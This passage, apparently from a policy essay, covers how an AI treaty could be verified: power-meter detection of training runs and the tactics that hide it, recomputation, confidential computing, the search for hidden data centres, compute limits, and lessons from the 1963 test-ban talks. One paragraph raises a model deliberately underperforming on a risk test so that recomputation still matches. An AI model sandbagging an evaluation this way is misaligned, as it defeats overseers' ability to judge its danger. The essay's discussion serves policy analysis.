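The method depends on a good recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously whenever the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice those alarms. It is worse if the operator trains a model during the recording, because the monitor may then miss later training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with training they arranged themselves. Kimpson's experiment also used a small model on one chip, whereas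 the largest training runs use thousands of chips.

A treaty is more likely to allow meters on a building's power supply than a probe on every chip. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated readings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

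They then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked well. In its strongest form it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small trials, training an equally good model while hiding it this way took 93 to 267% more compute. These results are encouraging for the inspecting state, but they come from a simulated data centre and still need to be confirmed at a real one.

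### How much computing a meter can miss

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing a site has done. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the format of the numbers and on the data. It varied about 25-fold in measurements of Nvidia's A100, an older chip. The same reading can therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

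Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most computing a state could hide from an inspector who measures power draw. They expressed it as a share of declared capacity, meaning what the chips could do if they ran only the declared type of work at full speed. Hidden work can use only as much energy as the inspecting state might mistake for declared work, and only the time that the declared work leaves free.

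In the worst case, the declared work fills 42% of the capacity. Hidden work could use the other 58% of the time, and in a number format that runs twice as fast it would reach 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the declared capacity. The figure falls as the inspecting state learns more:

| What the inspecting state knows | Hidden computing it cannot exclude, as a share of declared capacity | Equivalent at a site with 10,000 chips |
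|---|---|---|
| The power reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 11,600 chips |
| Also how much energy the declared work takes when run again | 0.34 | 3,400 chips |
| Also that any hidden work resembles AI models already measured | 0.071 | 710 chips |
| Also that the chips were in use throughout, so none was cold | 0.059 | 590 chips |

The last column multiplies the share by 10,000. It is only an illustration, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and have no formula for a whole site. The worst case may also be impossible to achieve. In a trial, they hid 0.41 of declared capacity, which would be 4,100 chips' worth at a 10,000-chip site.

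The figures in every row after the first depend on the inspecting state knowing how fast the chips' internal clocks were running, which it has no practical way to find out yet. Without that knowledge, the figure would stay at about 1 even if the state ran the declared work again. A power meter can therefore support recomputation and network taps but cannot replace them.

These studies also test Koonin's claim that training a model with 70 billion parameters looks the same as forecasting the weather. The claim looks doubtful when a probe is on the chip, since Gargiulo and Kulp could usually tell training from other work. It is more plausible when a meter measures the whole building. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Kimpson and colleagues also accept that other work with a similar rhythm could set off their detector.

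None of the studies compared a training run of that size with a weather forecast on a large cluster, so the claim remains open at the scale Koonin had in mind. But an inspecting state would not have to rely on power use alone. If an operator declared a weather forecast, the inspecting state could ask for random segments of it and have them rerun on the trusted cluster.

### Checking without exposing secrets

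Every additional probe or tap worsens the secrecy problem, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe as a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections reassure one side that the other is complying, but they "might also reveal vulnerabilities that could be exploited" in an arms race or war (quoted in Lamberth and Scharre 2023). An agreement is possible only if some form of inspection reveals enough to satisfy one state without endangering the other. The problem is acute for recomputation because it requires the model's weights.

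One response is to share less information at first. A 2026 proposal in War on the Rocks would give a joint secretariat narrowly defined records of chip use. The secretariat would ask for more access only if the records pointed to a violation.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) offers a more ambitious reply, which is to have devices do the inspecting and release only the answer about compliance. Unlike a human inspector, who remembers what they see, a program can discard everything except the result, and both states can read its code before it runs. The inspected state would run the agreed program on its secret data, and the inspecting state would learn only whether the data met the rule. The same method can keep the test questions secret from the developer.

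UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this while keeping their data private from one another. They used confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips that protects data while a program is using it. Harack considers this good enough for commercial models, but not for state secrets if the United States or China made a serious effort to break it. He proposes handling state secrets in a neutral data centre under joint supervision, much like the one in the Oxford report, but nobody has built such a centre. For now, his reply works better for a company and its regulator than for two rival powers.

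### The pilots, and what they leave open

Some of this equipment is now in trials. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system, with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. There, a government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

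Both companies build verification tools, so they have an interest in the field's success. Amodo also supplied the H200 and sensing equipment that Kimpson used. Lucid's arrangement should be more convincing to a sceptic because the company does not control the tests. Some demand for the tools comes from the AI industry itself. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

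Even if the pilots succeed, confirming which workload ran does not show that the model is safe. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rule might fail to address the danger even if a state could prove that a model stayed below a compute limit or scored below a threshold on a risk test. In the weapons example, recomputation could confirm that the model answering users' requests was the one that passed the test. If that model had deliberately underperformed on the test, every recomputed segment would still match.

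## Finding undeclared computers and deciding how much doubt to accept

Network taps, power meters and recomputation work only at sites that a state has declared. To check whether that state also has a large undeclared data centre, the inspecting state has to search without knowing where to look.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten verification methods and sorts them by how much cooperation they need. Five need none from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three require inspectors to visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. Two need special chips that report their own location or raise an alarm when someone misuses them. An inspecting state would have to start with the methods that need no cooperation, because a government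 that denies having a data centre would not let inspectors visit it.

Wasil and colleagues also listed ways to defeat these methods. A state could put its data centre inside a power plant to disguise the electricity use, buy chips through shell companies, and keep the staff small so that few people could talk. It could also build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. They expected a combination of methods to make up for the weaknesses of each. If four independent methods each had a 30% chance of finding a site, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would find it (1 − 0.7^4). In practice the methods are not independent, because a small site on a military base would involve fewer purchases, permits and potential whistleblowers, which would weaken several methods at once.

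### How small a site can hide

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked at what size these methods stop working. The research group Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each. Sales records also show who bought a chip but not where it is now.

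New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, a state could fill a hidden site only with chips it already had. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states expecting a ban might therefore stockpile chips before it starts.

Cooling equipment is the best clue visible from the air. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (the compute of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

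Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an inspecting state could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them, and that smaller sites would be much harder to detect. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis, which used software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. An intelligence agency with better images and other sources might find smaller sites.

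A state that tried to hide its site would be more likely to escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but this would not show that the site held AI chips, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have such loads too. The inspecting state would also need records from a rival's utility.

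Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could hide computers on the seabed. They estimate that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts. A submarine cable could carry that much power, and the sea would cool the site. Satellites would probably detect no warming at the surface once it was running. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the site, probably inside the state's territorial waters.

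Computers hidden at sea would be hard to repair. During 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Many common faults require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand, so a state would need either a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship, which satellites could spot. Construction would also be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps half of those or fewer can lay the power cables such a site needs. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

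### What a hidden site could do

Suppose a state hid 10,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and used them at 40% of that speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The site would perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

Wasil and colleagues estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 used about 10^25 operations for training, and the hidden site could perform more than three times as many. Meta used about 885,000 chip-days over 54 days to train Llama 3 405B, while the hidden site could supply a million in 100 days. A site that satellites might only just detect could therefore train a model on the scale of the largest of 2024, and the better methods of 2026 would make that model more capable.

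Whether this broke an agreement would depend on the limit. The strictest that Koopmanschap and Barten list is 10^24 operations, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. Other proposals set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27. At the same speed per chip, hidden sites would reach these limits in the following times:

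| Limit on one training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A strict limit is harder to police. A site of 1,000 chips, which a satellite would probably miss, could break the strictest limit in a month but would need 79 years to break the loosest. But the loosest limit allows a hundred times as much compute as the best models of 2024 used.

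### What counting chips misses

Any such limit goes out of date as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 3,300 next year at the slow rate and about 170 at the fast rate. Satellites can't reliably find a site of either size. This affects the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks most, because a model that can help make a pathogen is no less dangerous when it takes less compute to train.

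Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps only a few compared with 10,000 to 100,000, according to Barnett. A model can also solve harder problems by reasoning for longer before it answers, which requires no new training run that an inspector could detect. This problem affects the red line on cyberattacks most, because an agent can keep working on a target for as long as its owner pays for the chips. It also affects the red line on replication, because a copy needs only enough chips to run. Reasoning on a very large scale might again require a large site, as Barnett points out, and inspectors would have a better chance of finding that.

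Some AI research needs very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small trials fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, but the early work could stay hidden. This gap mainly weakens the ban on self-improvement, since an AI system that does research could develop better methods at a small site.

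A secret project's researchers may be easier to find than its computers. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective of 28 mechanisms for exposing secret projects. One model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But as AI takes over more of the research, a secret project needs fewer people who might expose it. Inspectors could still check the training at declared sites for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder for a state to develop an idea in secret and then exploit it in its largest data centres.

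A state may not need to train a model if it can download an open-weight one. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Epoch AI put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that gap persists, by next summer anyone will be able to download a model with the cyber skills of today's best closed models. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and Barnett calls verifying that a model has been deleted an unsolved problem.

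The lines on weapons, cyberattacks and replication are the most at risk from publicly released models. A public model adds little to the temptation to cheat, because it gives neither state an advantage over the other. But the Beijing lines apply to anyone who runs a system, including groups that have signed nothing. Two states could agree not to release models above a certain level of ability, and checking that would be fairly easy because everyone can see a public release, although a secret transfer to an ally would be harder to detect.

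Chip counts are least relevant to deception and power seeking, which depend more on how developers train a model and what they let it do.

### Three inspections or seven

Since none of these methods can give the inspecting state certainty, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced that decision in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not figures from technical experts.

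Seismology could not settle how many inspections were enough, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would catch it 6% of the time with three visits and 14% with seven. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven visits would make detection certain, and either might deter a government that feared exposure. The negotiations for a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

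Opponents of the ban also had a real technical worry, because a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. They assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret. Daley expects similar disputes about how large a hidden AI training run inspectors must be able to catch, with what probability and how quickly. An opponent could object that inspectors might miss a site with 1,000 chips, and a supporter could reply that only a site with 100,000 would matter.

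Daley also argues that better monitoring can worsen the trade-off between transparency and security, making an agreement harder to reach. In Daley's example, the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, these records could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how fast a country could mobilise its chips. Better analysis would extract more from the same records, and a rival could store them until its software improved. The inspected state would therefore hand over less. The inspecting state would then be less certain and ask for more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

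The argument shows that this could happen but not how often it does. The test ban is weak evidence for it, because the problem in 1963 was inadequate seismographs, and better ones would have reduced the need for visits. The test ban is stronger evidence that what counts as adequate verification depends on governments' judgment rather than on instruments.

One of Daley's remedies is "filterability": monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what the other side collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a state. Another remedy is to test doubts about the monitoring by having expert teams try to evade it, under assumptions both sides had agreed in advance, and having others repeat the tests. This would make it harder for an opponent to present every imaginable trick as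 a fatal flaw.

Daley also wants the two countries to test equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted for its verification system. Similar work on AI would need to produce results much faster. Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion but not to end it.

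### Catching cheating in time

Defenders of verification increasingly accept that it will be imperfect. Shlomit Wagman is a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that verification need only make cheating detectable and damaging enough that a state does better by complying. Daley similarly wants to make "consequential cheating detectable early enough to answer".

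This is a reasonable standard for very large projects. If a state needed 100,000 chips to gain a decisive lead, the construction, power supply and months of training would give its rival many chances to notice. A site with 10,000 chips would give its rival far fewer chances. An annual satellite survey would have only a 27% chance of falling within the site's 100-day training run, although construction would allow more time to detect it. Finding the building afterwards would not undo the training, because the state could already have copied the model elsewhere. Daley therefore wants evidence from declared sites during training, but a hidden site would not supply any.

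The standard fails where a small operation can do serious harm. Someone who uses a downloaded model for a cyberattack needs only a few chips, so there is no build-up to detect. Wagman proposes that states agree on early warning signs, such as AI systems rapidly taking over AI research, and pause specified work when they appear. That would help with timing, but many of the signs would appear inside laboratories, so each state would again need access to the other's secrets.

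An early warning helps only if states act on it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how states should respond once they detect a violation. Daley suggests graduated penalties, such as extra inspections or suspended market access. Barnett thinks military force might be necessary in extreme cases but notes that leaders may be unwilling to commit to it. A state that expects a weak response may cheat even if it expects to be caught.

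### What companies and governments did in 2026

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government for pacing tools. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They said the world lacks such tools today and wanted an international effort to develop them. The statement contains no verification terms.

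In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access much like that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Amodei also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Wagman objects that evaluators inside companies solve the problem "inside the lab, not between strategic rivals".

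The same month, the American and Chinese presidents met at the White House. According to the American account, they agreed to set up the incident channel that their negotiators had discussed and to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither comes with a means of enforcement or verification, and regards both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that may reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

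Chinese officials have often called for international rules. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, collects their statements. In 2023, for example, China's ambassador to the United Nations called for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". None of the statements in the memo includes an offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres.

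Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The proposal has four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). One would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks. That is a form of verification, but it applies to companies, and none of the guardrails provides for one state to inspect another.
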